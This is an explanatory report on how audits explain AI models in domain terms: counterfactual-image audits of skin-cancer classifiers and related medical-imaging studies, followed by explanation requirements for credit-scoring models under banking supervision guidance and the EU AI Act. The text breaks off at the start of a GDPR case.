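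## Skin-cancer classifiers: explanations in dermatologists' terms

Someone has to describe a skin-cancer classifier's behaviour in medical terms before anyone can judge whether it works acceptably. Its inputs are pixels, and a contribution of 0.002 from one pixel means nothing to a doctor. An auditor of a loan model, by contrast, starts with inputs that already have names, such as income.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, May 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes such as moles, and explained how they work in dermatologists' terms. This audit is the founding example of explanations in a field's own terms. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image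 classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

| Classifier | Origin | Training images | How the auditors got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Copy of an academic classifier hailed as "dermatologist-level" | Dermoscopic and clinical | Public weights |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Clinical | Public weights |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unknown | Extracted from the Android app |
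| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unknown | Extracted from the Android app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Scaled-down copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic | Retrained by the auditors |

Dermoscopic images come from a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin, while clinical images come from ordinary cameras. The apps matter because people use them without a doctor. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and one of the audit's two senior authors, says in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that consumers "really don't know what they're getting".

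### Why heatmaps were not enough

Researchers usually explain an image classifier with a heatmap, a kind of feature attribution. DeGrave and colleagues tried three ways of making one. Expected Gradients measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each pixel. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing blocks of pixels with the image's average colour, which took about an hour per image. Grad-CAM uses the network's intermediate results. The researchers learned only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion, and even this finding depended on the method.

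A heatmap shows which part of an image affects a classifier's output, but dermatologists need to know which attribute of the image matters. They may describe a lesion as dark and multicoloured, with an irregular network of pigment. These attributes all occupy the same patch of skin, so a heatmap that highlights the patch is consistent with any of them. Other attributes, such as the colour balance of the whole photograph, have no specific region to highlight. Even a heatmap with perfect fidelity could therefore fail to show an auditor which attribute the classifier used.

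Heatmaps are more useful for finding a problem when it has a specific location in the image. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes how researchers combined heatmaps with comparisons between groups of patients and found that a pneumonia classifier was inferring the patient's hospital from the markers that show left and right on an X-ray. But several teams that built COVID-19 classifiers published only one to three heatmaps each, and DeGrave doubts that such a cursory check could reveal errors.

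Heatmaps can be unstable even when a lesion's location is known. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) tested two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and with rotation of the image, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions' true locations better than Eigen CAM and reflected the detector's workings more faithfully. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was, but real mammograms may give different results.

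Lago and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration, though they don't speak for it. They propose assessing explanations in medical imaging for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Only explanations that pass the first three would go on to costly tests with clinicians. The team doesn't set pass marks because these would differ between tasks.

Screening explanations for plausibility first would be a mistake in an audit, though it makes sense for a manufacturer deciding what to show clinicians. If a heatmap correctly highlighted the hospital marker in the pneumonia case, it would score badly on plausibility because radiologists would expect it to highlight the lungs. The screening would then discard the explanation an auditor most needs.

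### From pixels to attributes

DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images instead. They altered a photograph of a lesion until the classifier gave a different answer, then asked dermatologists what had changed. For example, the version of one lesion that the classifier Scanoma labeled benign had lighter pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

To make such images, they adapted a technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Write f(x) for the classifier's score for image x, from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that melanoma is more likely. The researchers divided this scale into ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9. They then trained a second network, the generator G, which takes an image x and a bin number c and produces a changed image G(x, c). Its training rewards three things:

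- The new image looks real. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The classifier's score falls near the middle of the chosen bin, so that f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05.
- The change is reversible. If x belongs in bin c and the generator moves it to another bin c′ and back again, the result is close to the original: G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x.

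The weight on reversibility affects how much the image changes. The technique's inventors suggested 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3, which made the differences visible to people. Unlike the nearest approved point in the loan model, these counterfactuals therefore change the input more than is needed to alter the decision.

Each of the five classifiers needed two generators, one for dermoscopic images and one for clinical images, for a total of ten. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, a public archive, and 889 clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection drawn from online dermatology atlases.

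The generator then made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing either with the original. If the generator slightly blurs every image it makes, for example, both versions will be blurred, so the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for something that affects the classifier.

The two versions of each image then had to fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, and two dermatologists rejected any with visible artefacts. To compare the classifiers on the same lesions, the researchers kept an image only if its versions passed both checks for all five. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

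Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, annotated every pair independently. They didn't know which version was which or which classifier the pair came from, and the software shuffled the order. They first said which image looked more like a melanoma, then recorded each attribute that differed and in which direction. For the first 100 pairs, they described the attributes in their own words. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions into a list, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one attribute. For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists chose from this list but could still add new attributes.

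Finally, the researchers turned hundreds of local explanations into a global one by calculating how often the dermatologists had noted each attribute for each classifier. They assigned an attribute a direction only if it was stronger in one version at least about twice as often as in the other. If the lesion was darker in the malignant version of 60 pairs and in the benign version of 20, they would count darkness as pointing towards melanoma. If the counts were 60 and 40, they would assign no direction.

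### What the dermatologists found

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both types of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The other main findings were a mix of familiar signs of melanoma and attributes with little or no role in diagnosis.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Use in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
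| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma for all five | Sign of melanoma |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines; may indicate sun damage |
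| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on clinical ones | None established |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | None established |
| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | None established |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma on clinical images, most often for SIIM-ISIC | None established |

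The classifiers differed much more in their response to the surrounding skin than to the lesion. This is suspicious because all five do much the same job, and a real sign of melanoma shouldn't make one classifier more likely to predict melanoma and another less likely.

Individual errors also involved a mixture of medically reasonable and questionable cues. Scanoma wrongly classified one benign lesion as melanoma partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team would have wanted a biopsy too. Another of Scanoma's false alarms is harder to defend because a lack of texture in the surrounding skin contributed to it. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but correctly classified a version of the image with lighter pigment, more redness and less hair around the lesion. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma.

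Even experts can find it hard to tell whether an attribute is spurious. The preprint notes that brown spots around a lesion may reflect the patient's age or sun exposure but appear in no established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma. In the dissertation, DeGrave adds a study that found sun damage around melanomas more often than around ordinary moles. It also found that people diagnosed another kind of lesion better when they considered the damage around it. An auditor who only checked the attributes against the guidelines would have flagged the brown spots as spurious, even though they may be useful for diagnosis.

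The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which version of a lesion looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, which agreed with them less often than chance on dermoscopic images, a type of image not in its training data. Scanoma agreed with them most often on both types of image, but other classifiers detected melanoma more accurately, so agreement with experts on these pairs is a poor substitute for testing accuracy.

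The researchers also ran that test, using DDI, an external dataset of 282 clinical images from Stanford. No developer could have trained on these images, because they became public only after the researchers had obtained the classifiers. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on DDI, although one of them, SIIM-ISIC, had scored 0.966 on held-out images from its own training collection, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. DDI is a hard test because it has more dark skin, rarer conditions and lesions that doctors had found worrying enough to biopsy. The counterfactuals suggest why a classifier might fail on such images, but they can't show how much each attribute contributed to the failure.

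### Does the classifier use what differs?

If the generator's malignant version of a mole is both darker and redder, the classifier may be responding only to the darkness, with the redness a side effect of how the generator works. DeGrave and colleagues argue that their method rules this out and that every attribute that differs is important to the classifier, but their evidence supports a weaker claim.

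The original technique had this flaw because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that the classifier scored similarly. The generator could therefore fool the discriminator by adding any feature common among those images, whether or not the classifier used it. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare generated images with all real images.

To test the change, they trained a classifier on ordinary images and then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train two generators. Because the classifier's training images didn't contain the dot, it was unlikely to depend on it. The generator with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged, but the one with the old discriminator altered it, which could have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the classifier relied on the dot.

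This is a good test, but a generator can easily leave a dot in the corner unchanged. Other attributes occur together in real photographs, and a generator that has to produce realistic images may change them together. An important example is surrounding skin that looks darker, either because the patient has darker skin or because the room was badly lit. The preprint acknowledges that the counterfactuals can't separate these two causes. DeGrave later tried to separate them by changing the brightness of images directly, but the conclusions varied considerably with the method. It would be worrying if a classifier responded to dark skin itself, but also if it responded to lighting and colour, because cameras often capture these less well on dark skin.

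The preprint states that three classifiers base their decisions partly on irregular pigment networks, but in the dissertation DeGrave writes more cautiously, saying only that the classifiers' counterfactuals displayed such networks. DeGrave also acknowledges that the method does not show how attributes interact. For example, the totals would not reveal whether a classifier responds to redness only in dark lesions.

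The most convincing evidence comes from changing one attribute directly. The researchers had no reliable way to do this for most attributes, but software can change an image's colour precisely. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded each classifier's response. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. Other investigators had already done a physical version of this test by applying violet surgical ink to patients' skin and comparing a classifier's output before and after. They found that the classifier, which was approved for use in Europe, relied partly on the ink.

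The colour test also shows that how often dermatologists note an attribute is a poor measure of its effect. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in as many as 42% of pairs. But the colour shift had its largest average effect on DeepDerm, lowering its score by 0.17, which is enough to change the answer for a lesion near the threshold.

Showing that a classifier doesn't use an attribute is even harder. Generators of this kind struggle with large changes of shape, so they may never vary a lesion's size, although diameter is on a standard checklist of melanoma warning signs. Dermatologists can also miss a change that strongly affects the classifier. Other AI systems can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and researchers have only partly worked out how. In this audit, the two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction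 of an attribute's effect but not on how often it occurred.

The findings come from 192 images whose counterfactuals looked good for every classifier, so the screening may have excluded lesions that are hard to alter convincingly. Stability is less of a concern, because when the researchers trained a generator for Scanoma again, the new counterfactuals varied the same key attributes.

### Other ways to make the images

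*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes how a team at Google applied StylEx, a method that varies one attribute at a time, to eight prediction tasks on eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. StylEx also trains a generator for a fixed classifier, but then automatically selects the attributes that most affect the predictions. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts interprets those attributes.

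The Google team began with tasks where doctors already knew what to expect. For cataracts, StylEx produced the spoke-like opacities typical of the disease. This check shows that StylEx can find a relevant attribute, which complements the red dot check of whether a method can ignore an irrelevant one.

Other results show why the panel needed more than medical knowledge. Thicker eyeliner led one classifier to predict lower haemoglobin, a component of blood. Eyeliner was probably standing in for sex, since women wear more make-up than men and tend to have less haemoglobin. In chest X-rays, a lower collarbone affected predictions of race, probably because of how the patients were positioned rather than their anatomy. The collarbone appears in a different place when a patient is X-rayed in bed instead of standing, and the team found that the proportions of racial groups in the dataset differed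 between the two kinds of X-ray, in the direction the attribute suggested. A radiologist could have described the collarbone accurately and still missed this explanation.

Lang and Cole-Lewis describe the attributes as hypotheses and warn that they don't establish causality. An auditor has to separate what affects the prediction from what affects the blood. Changing the eyeliner changes the prediction, which is evidence that the classifier responds to eyeliner or to something that changes with it, but not that eyeliner has anything to do with blood.

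Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to any use of generators, because using one means explaining one black box with another. An auditor may be unable to tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about realistic images. Their method starts with an image classified as healthy and finds the most similar image classified as diseased. It then identifies a minimal set of pixels that accounts for the diseased classification. It shifts the colours in a small patch of the healthy image towards the colours of those pixels, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the classification changes.

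They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. The better of their two variants changed the classification of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images within set limits on how different the new image could look. Two methods that used generators often succeeded only by changing the image much more, and some of the resulting images showed a completely different lesion. One of these generators also turned different originals into very similar images, which suggests it had learned only one way to change the classification.

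These results make the worry about generators more concrete, but Kelly and colleagues did not test the generators from the dermatology audit, which had the improved discriminator and were screened by dermatologists. Their own method changes a patch, so it is badly suited to finding effects of colour balance across the whole image. It also doesn't aim for realism. Kelly and colleagues rightly argue that an audit should expose meaningless changes that produce a diagnosis, but DeGrave and colleagues required realism so that doctors could interpret the differences. A dermatologist may have no word for a small patch of altered pixels, and Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing.

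### Counterfactuals against heatmaps for single X-rays

The dermatology audit combined many explanations, so it doesn't show that a doctor can spot a wrong prediction from a single counterfactual. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) directly compares counterfactuals with heatmaps. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 predictions of conditions such as a collapsed lung. Half of the predictions were false positives, in which the classifier had reported a condition that was absent according to the image's label.

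The radiologists saw each prediction twice, once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a counterfactual. The counterfactual was a short looping video in which the features behind the prediction gradually disappeared, and a heatmap marked the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. With a perfect explanation, they would give every correct prediction a 5 and every false positive a 1.

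| Predictions | Change in confidence, correct predictions | Change in confidence, false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six conditions | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Compared with heatmaps, counterfactuals made the radiologists slightly more confident overall when the classifier was right, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.01). The increase for false positives was not significant (p = 0.57), so counterfactuals did not make the radiologists more sceptical when the classifier was wrong. The result for false positives matters more to an auditor looking for faults.

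The study had only two readers, so it can't settle whether counterfactuals help, but its results for masses hint at when they might. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrinking. One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier recognised a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Comparisons between groups of patients have confirmed this fault in other classifiers. A counterfactual may therefore be more useful for suggesting a fault to test than for judging a single prediction. DeGrave likewise describes the dermatology method as suited to large-scale auditing but not directly applicable to helping doctors with individual cases.

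### What the medical terms added and what they cost

The dermatologists' terms made it possible to compare the classifiers with medical practice. A heatmap could not have shown that DeepDerm responds to an irregular pigment network, which is reasonable, and to a pink tint, which almost certainly isn't. The terms also helped identify practical tests. After the dermatologists described images as "pinker" all over, the researchers could connect this with lighting and camera settings. DeGrave and colleagues therefore advise regulators to check whether the test data cover the lighting, cameras and skin tones that a classifier will meet in use.

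The audit did not produce a verdict because it had no criterion to apply. Guidelines for diagnosing melanoma list signs of the disease and don't forbid a classifier to respond to hair. A regulator could write a criterion, for example that ordinary differences in white balance must not change the diagnosis. An auditor could then test whether a classifier meets it by altering the colours of a large sample of images, without a generator, a dermatologist or the classifier's weights. An explanation that requires all three is most useful before the criterion is written, when nobody yet knows to test colour.

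The audit took a lot of work, mainly from the dermatologists. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent about 24 hours on the 960 pairs, in addition to the screening. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. An auditor would have to repeat much of this work for every new classifier, and possibly for every update.

Some of the labelling could be automatic. According to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024), MONET connects images of skin diseases with medical terms. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford introduced the model in 2024 and propose it for auditing both datasets and classifiers. It learned from publicly available medical literature and textbooks, according to *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*. With such labels, an auditor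 could compare a classifier's errors on thousands of images with and without hair. This would show only that hair and errors occur together, and dermatologists would still have to check the labels. The auditor would also need to suspect hair, or have it on a list of terms to try, whereas the dermatologists in the audit could report whatever they noticed.

DeGrave and colleagues' method also requires access to the classifier's weights, because the generator learns from gradients calculated from them. Kelly and colleagues' method needs only the classifier's answers, though many of them, so it may suit an auditor with black-box access. DeGrave and colleagues had to leave out several prominent systems because the developers wouldn't share the weights. They could audit the two apps because the weights were in the files that users download, which wouldn't be the case if the companies ran the classifiers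 on their own servers. ModelDerm's developers withheld the weights of their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, so the auditors examined the 2018 version instead of the one approved for European patients.

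## Credit scoring: what bank supervisors and European law ask explanations to show

A bank that scores loan applicants has several written criteria to apply, whereas the auditors of the skin-cancer classifiers had none. Bank supervisors, data protection law and the EU's AI Act all call for explanations of a credit model, but for different readers and as evidence of different things.

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples is a bank that wants to replace its three-term formula with several hundred decision trees, because their combined score predicts defaults better. Unlike the formula, several hundred trees are too much for anyone to read and understand. The bank has to explain the new model to its own validators and auditors, and then to its supervisor. If it operates in the EU, it also has to explain the model to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, and explain its decisions to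 the applicants it refuses.

### What a bank has to explain to itself

Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the financial harm that a flawed or misused model can do to the bank itself. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors around the world. They reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but a bank would struggle to meet several of their requirements with a model it can't explain.

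One of these is documentation, in which the developers have to set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. For the trees, they can describe the training data and the algorithm exactly and still be unable to explain why a particular applicant scored 8.

Validators, who must be independent of the developers, then judge whether the model is conceptually sound, that is, whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose. They need a global explanation, such as how the score changes as income rises. If the score drops slightly when income goes from 4 to 5, the trees may have fit a chance pattern in a small group of past borrowers, or people with that income may really default more often.

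If the bank also uses the model to calculate how much capital it must hold, the results have to be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors who point out that a good AI model could fail this test, because its estimates can be better than a traditional model's but unintuitive. The test is also a problem for auditors, because a bank that needs an intuitive explanation has an incentive to try one method after another until it gets one, even if that explanation isn't faithful to the model.

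Senior managers and the board also have to understand the model well enough to challenge it, and some rules require an independent review of whether the model is appropriate. In all of these checks, the explanation is evidence that the bank understands its model well enough to control it. That evidence does not show whether the model treats applicants properly, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to the customers its models affect.

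The guidelines call for stricter checks on riskier models, and a lack of explainability can itself raise a model's risk rating. Explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find somewhat ironic. This is still reasonable, because a simple model such as a three-term formula doesn't need an elaborate explanation.

A bank that buys its model has a harder task, because the vendor may keep the workings secret. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. Supervisors respond to this differently. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a purchased model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available.

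### What LIME and SHAP tell an internal auditor

Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US agencies, a bank's internal auditors generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and don't repeat the validation. An internal auditor therefore needs a way to tell whether the validators' explanations can be trusted, more than she needs a new explanation of the model's trees.

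Those explanations are likely to include SHAP values, since SHAP and other rankings of inputs by importance were the most widely used methods in the UK survey. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of current methods:

- An explanation may not faithfully represent the model's decision.
- Small changes in the input can lead to drastically different explanations.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
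- No universally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- Misleading explanations can look plausible.

Some of these problems arise easily with decision trees. A tree splits applicants at thresholds, so its output changes in steps. Suppose the bank's trees together add 3 points to an applicant's score if their neighbourhood score is above 1.5, and nothing if it is below. The refused applicant has a neighbourhood score of 1, so they get no points.

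LIME fits its linear model to made-up applicants, and the analyst chooses how similar they should be to the real one. If the made-up applicants' neighbourhood scores lie within 0.4 of the real applicant's, none reaches the threshold, and LIME assigns neighbourhood no effect. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and all count equally, a quarter of the made-up applicants get the 3 points, and the best-fitting line rises by about 1.7 points for each unit of neighbourhood score.

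SHAP compares the refused applicant with the average over all applicants. If half of all applicants are above the threshold, the average applicant gets 1.5 points for neighbourhood, while the refused applicant gets 0. The trees add these points to the rest of the score, so the SHAP value for neighbourhood is −1.5, provided the inputs are independent.

An internal auditor could thus find 0, 1.7 and −1.5 in three validation reports on the same applicant, all calculated correctly. The numbers measure different things, and the auditor can't interpret any of them without knowing how far the analyst sampled or whom the analyst compared the applicant with.

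Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have to require several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough for a complex model. Using several methods helps only if someone can settle disagreements like this one. Attributions are hard to check because there is no accepted measure of their correctness, but an auditor can test a more specific statement directly. For example, one query is enough to find out whether "raising the neighbourhood score from 1 to 2 adds 3 points" is true of the trees. An internal auditor should therefore ask the validators to turn their attributions into predictions of this kind, then test a sample of them, including some for applicants near a threshold. It would also help if a second analyst produced the explanations again without seeing the first set.

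### Why auditors need more detail than customers

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors wants explanations tailored to their readers, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its 2025 guidance. Auditors and supervisors will need fuller technical information than policyholders. In the association's example, an insurer tells customers that their premium depended mainly on driving history (40%), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%).

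The old loan formula shows that such percentages can leave out a factor the formula uses. From the refused applicant's SHAP values, the bank could write that the refusal was due to neighbourhood (50%), income (33%) and employment (17%). If the bank instead compared the applicant with otherwise average people from the same kind of neighbourhood, it would attribute the refusal only to income (67%) and employment (33%).

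A customer may not want to read about comparison groups, but an auditor who sees only the second letter could miss the input that matters most. The auditor needs to know which comparison group was used, why it was chosen, and what the results are with other groups.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better. For example, a bank could tell applicants that they would have got the mortgage with 15% less debt. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Auditors face this limit too, so a complete technical file doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore want supervisors to train their staff, and note that even simple models can be hard to understand.

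The insurance supervisors accept that an insurer might use a complex system if it also uses tools such as SHAP or LIME, but they suggest considering a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools have limitations. This is good advice for credit scoring too, because a bank that keeps its formula can show the auditor the whole model on one line.

### Trading explanation for accuracy

Banks want complex models because they expect them to predict better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly recognise the trade-off between performance and explainability. Supervisors could first ask developers to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one in a variety of scenarios. A bolder step would be to allow a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models.

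They would limit such waivers to models that fall only a little short, and would consider how risky the use is. The bank would have to monitor the model's outputs and test often whether its results are stable and repeatable, with outsiders doing some of the testing. It might also need stricter data controls, more human oversight and circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme conditions. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly. If the model also determined how much capital the bank must hold, the supervisor could restrict it to certain kinds of loan or set a higher minimum for the result.

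The first difficulty is showing that a complex model is better. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a regional bank that used machine learning to monitor small-business loans. In 2022 its models identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Over 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default after the bank stepped in.

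These figures are hard to judge because the case includes neither a count of false alarms nor a simpler model for comparison. A bank that flagged every borrower would catch all the bad loans. Because most borrowers repay, it could probably also report that over 80% of those it flagged had avoided default. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a Canadian report whose authors doubt that complex models always predict better.

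A more serious problem is that the waiver depends on predicting defaults, and a proxy can improve the prediction. Suppose the trees outperform the formula partly because they infer applicants' ethnicity from address and spending, and past borrowers from one ethnic group defaulted more often. The bank would then get its waiver partly because of the proxy, and the lack of explanation would make the proxy harder to find. Stability tests and circuit breakers can catch erratic behaviour, but this model's refusals would be consistent. A supervisor who grants a waiver for credit scoring should therefore also require results for each group of applicants.

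The FSB's own proposal is milder. Under it, financial institutions should understand how explainable different types of AI are and, if appropriate and feasible, choose a more explainable one or consider other controls to compensate. The FSB calls its proposals a menu and does not intend them as an international standard.

### Which North American guidance applies in late 2026

US rules have changed since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote. Those authors relied partly on a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. When a model's soundness was difficult to evaluate, the handbook required checking whether its level of explainability was appropriate for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, withdrew the handbook's booklet on model risk and the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

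| Document | Status in December 2026 | Bearing on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk (2011) | Replaced in April 2026 | Business users should be able to question outputs that make no sense |
| OCC handbook booklet (2021) | Withdrawn in April 2026 | Explainability should suit the model's use |
| US revised guidance (April 2026) | Current, but not enforceable | "Interpretability measures" are one way to assess soundness |
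| OCC framework for examiners (November 2026) | Current, mainly for generative and agentic AI | Explainability can affect the risk rating |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 (2025) | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Explainability matters from design to deployment |

The bank's trees fall under the revised US guidance, which covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that checking a model's theoretical construction may be impractical for some models, and they mention interpretability measures or comparison with other models as alternatives. The bank could therefore validate its trees by comparing them with another model, without explaining any of their decisions.

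The agencies also state that they won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. So if an auditor finds that an American bank can't explain its tree-based models, that is a weakness but not a breach of this guidance.

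In November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses the government's new term for artificial intelligence, which an executive order had introduced. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC notes that it is more applicable to generative and agentic systems and refers examiners to the April guidance for other models.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use of AI. The framework creates no new expectations for banks. The firm also reports that a bank's legal obligations stay the same even when a system's opacity makes an outcome harder to explain.

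State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The federal agencies said in April they also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, so the American position may change again.

Canada is moving the other way. In *Guideline E-23* (2025), the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expects a bank to consider how much explainability a model needs when it first proposes the model, and to set requirements during development. Independent reviewers then evaluate whether the outputs are appropriately explainable, and the bank gives explanations to the people who need them when it starts using the model. OSFI says in the accompanying letter that it added this guidance because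 institutions had asked for more.

OSFI's new guideline, E-23, does not apply yet. It will replace a 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions, so Canadian banks still work under the older text (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). Even the new guideline sets no threshold, because OSFI varies the requirement with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. A bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify using the model anyway.

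### Four explanations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Four of its provisions call for some form of explanation.

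| Provision | Who explains to whom | What they must cover | What it should help to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Provider to the authorities | General logic, design choices, relevance of parameters, test results | The system meets the Act's requirements |
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits | The deployer can use the system properly |
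| Article 14 | Provider and deployer to the staff overseeing the system | Capacities, limits and tools for interpreting outputs | A person can notice an error and overrule the system |
| Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person can learn the basis of the decision |

Annex IV comes closest to what an auditor wants. The provider must document what the system optimises for and the assumptions behind its design, including assumptions about the groups of people it will assess. The provider must also describe the training data, the system's accuracy for specific groups and the tests for potentially discriminatory effects. So the Act requires test results as well as an account of the system's logic as evidence that the system treats groups fairly.

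But an outside auditor may never see the Annex IV file, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, without a notified body, and show the file to an authority on request. For banks, that authority is usually the financial supervisor, so the examiners who review model risk may also read the file. They will need to read it for a different purpose, since the Act protects applicants' fundamental rights, while model-risk rules mainly protect the bank.

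A bank that builds its own tree-based model is both provider and deployer, so Article 13 would require it to inform itself. The duty matters more when a bank buys a score from a specialist, because the provider must then supply instructions that let the bank interpret the score. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's capabilities for explaining its outputs. This could help the many firms that only partly understand the AI they buy.

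Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A chart of SHAP values next to each refusal would show that the bank has supplied a tool, but not that oversight works. To test that, an auditor has to look at what loan officers do with the chart, for example by slipping some wrong refusals into their work and counting how many they catch.

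These provisions of the Act set no minimum for fidelity or stability. They use phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" and "clear and meaningful", which an auditor can't turn into a pass mark without further standards or a court's interpretation.

### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice already interpreted similar words in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The words at issue entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.

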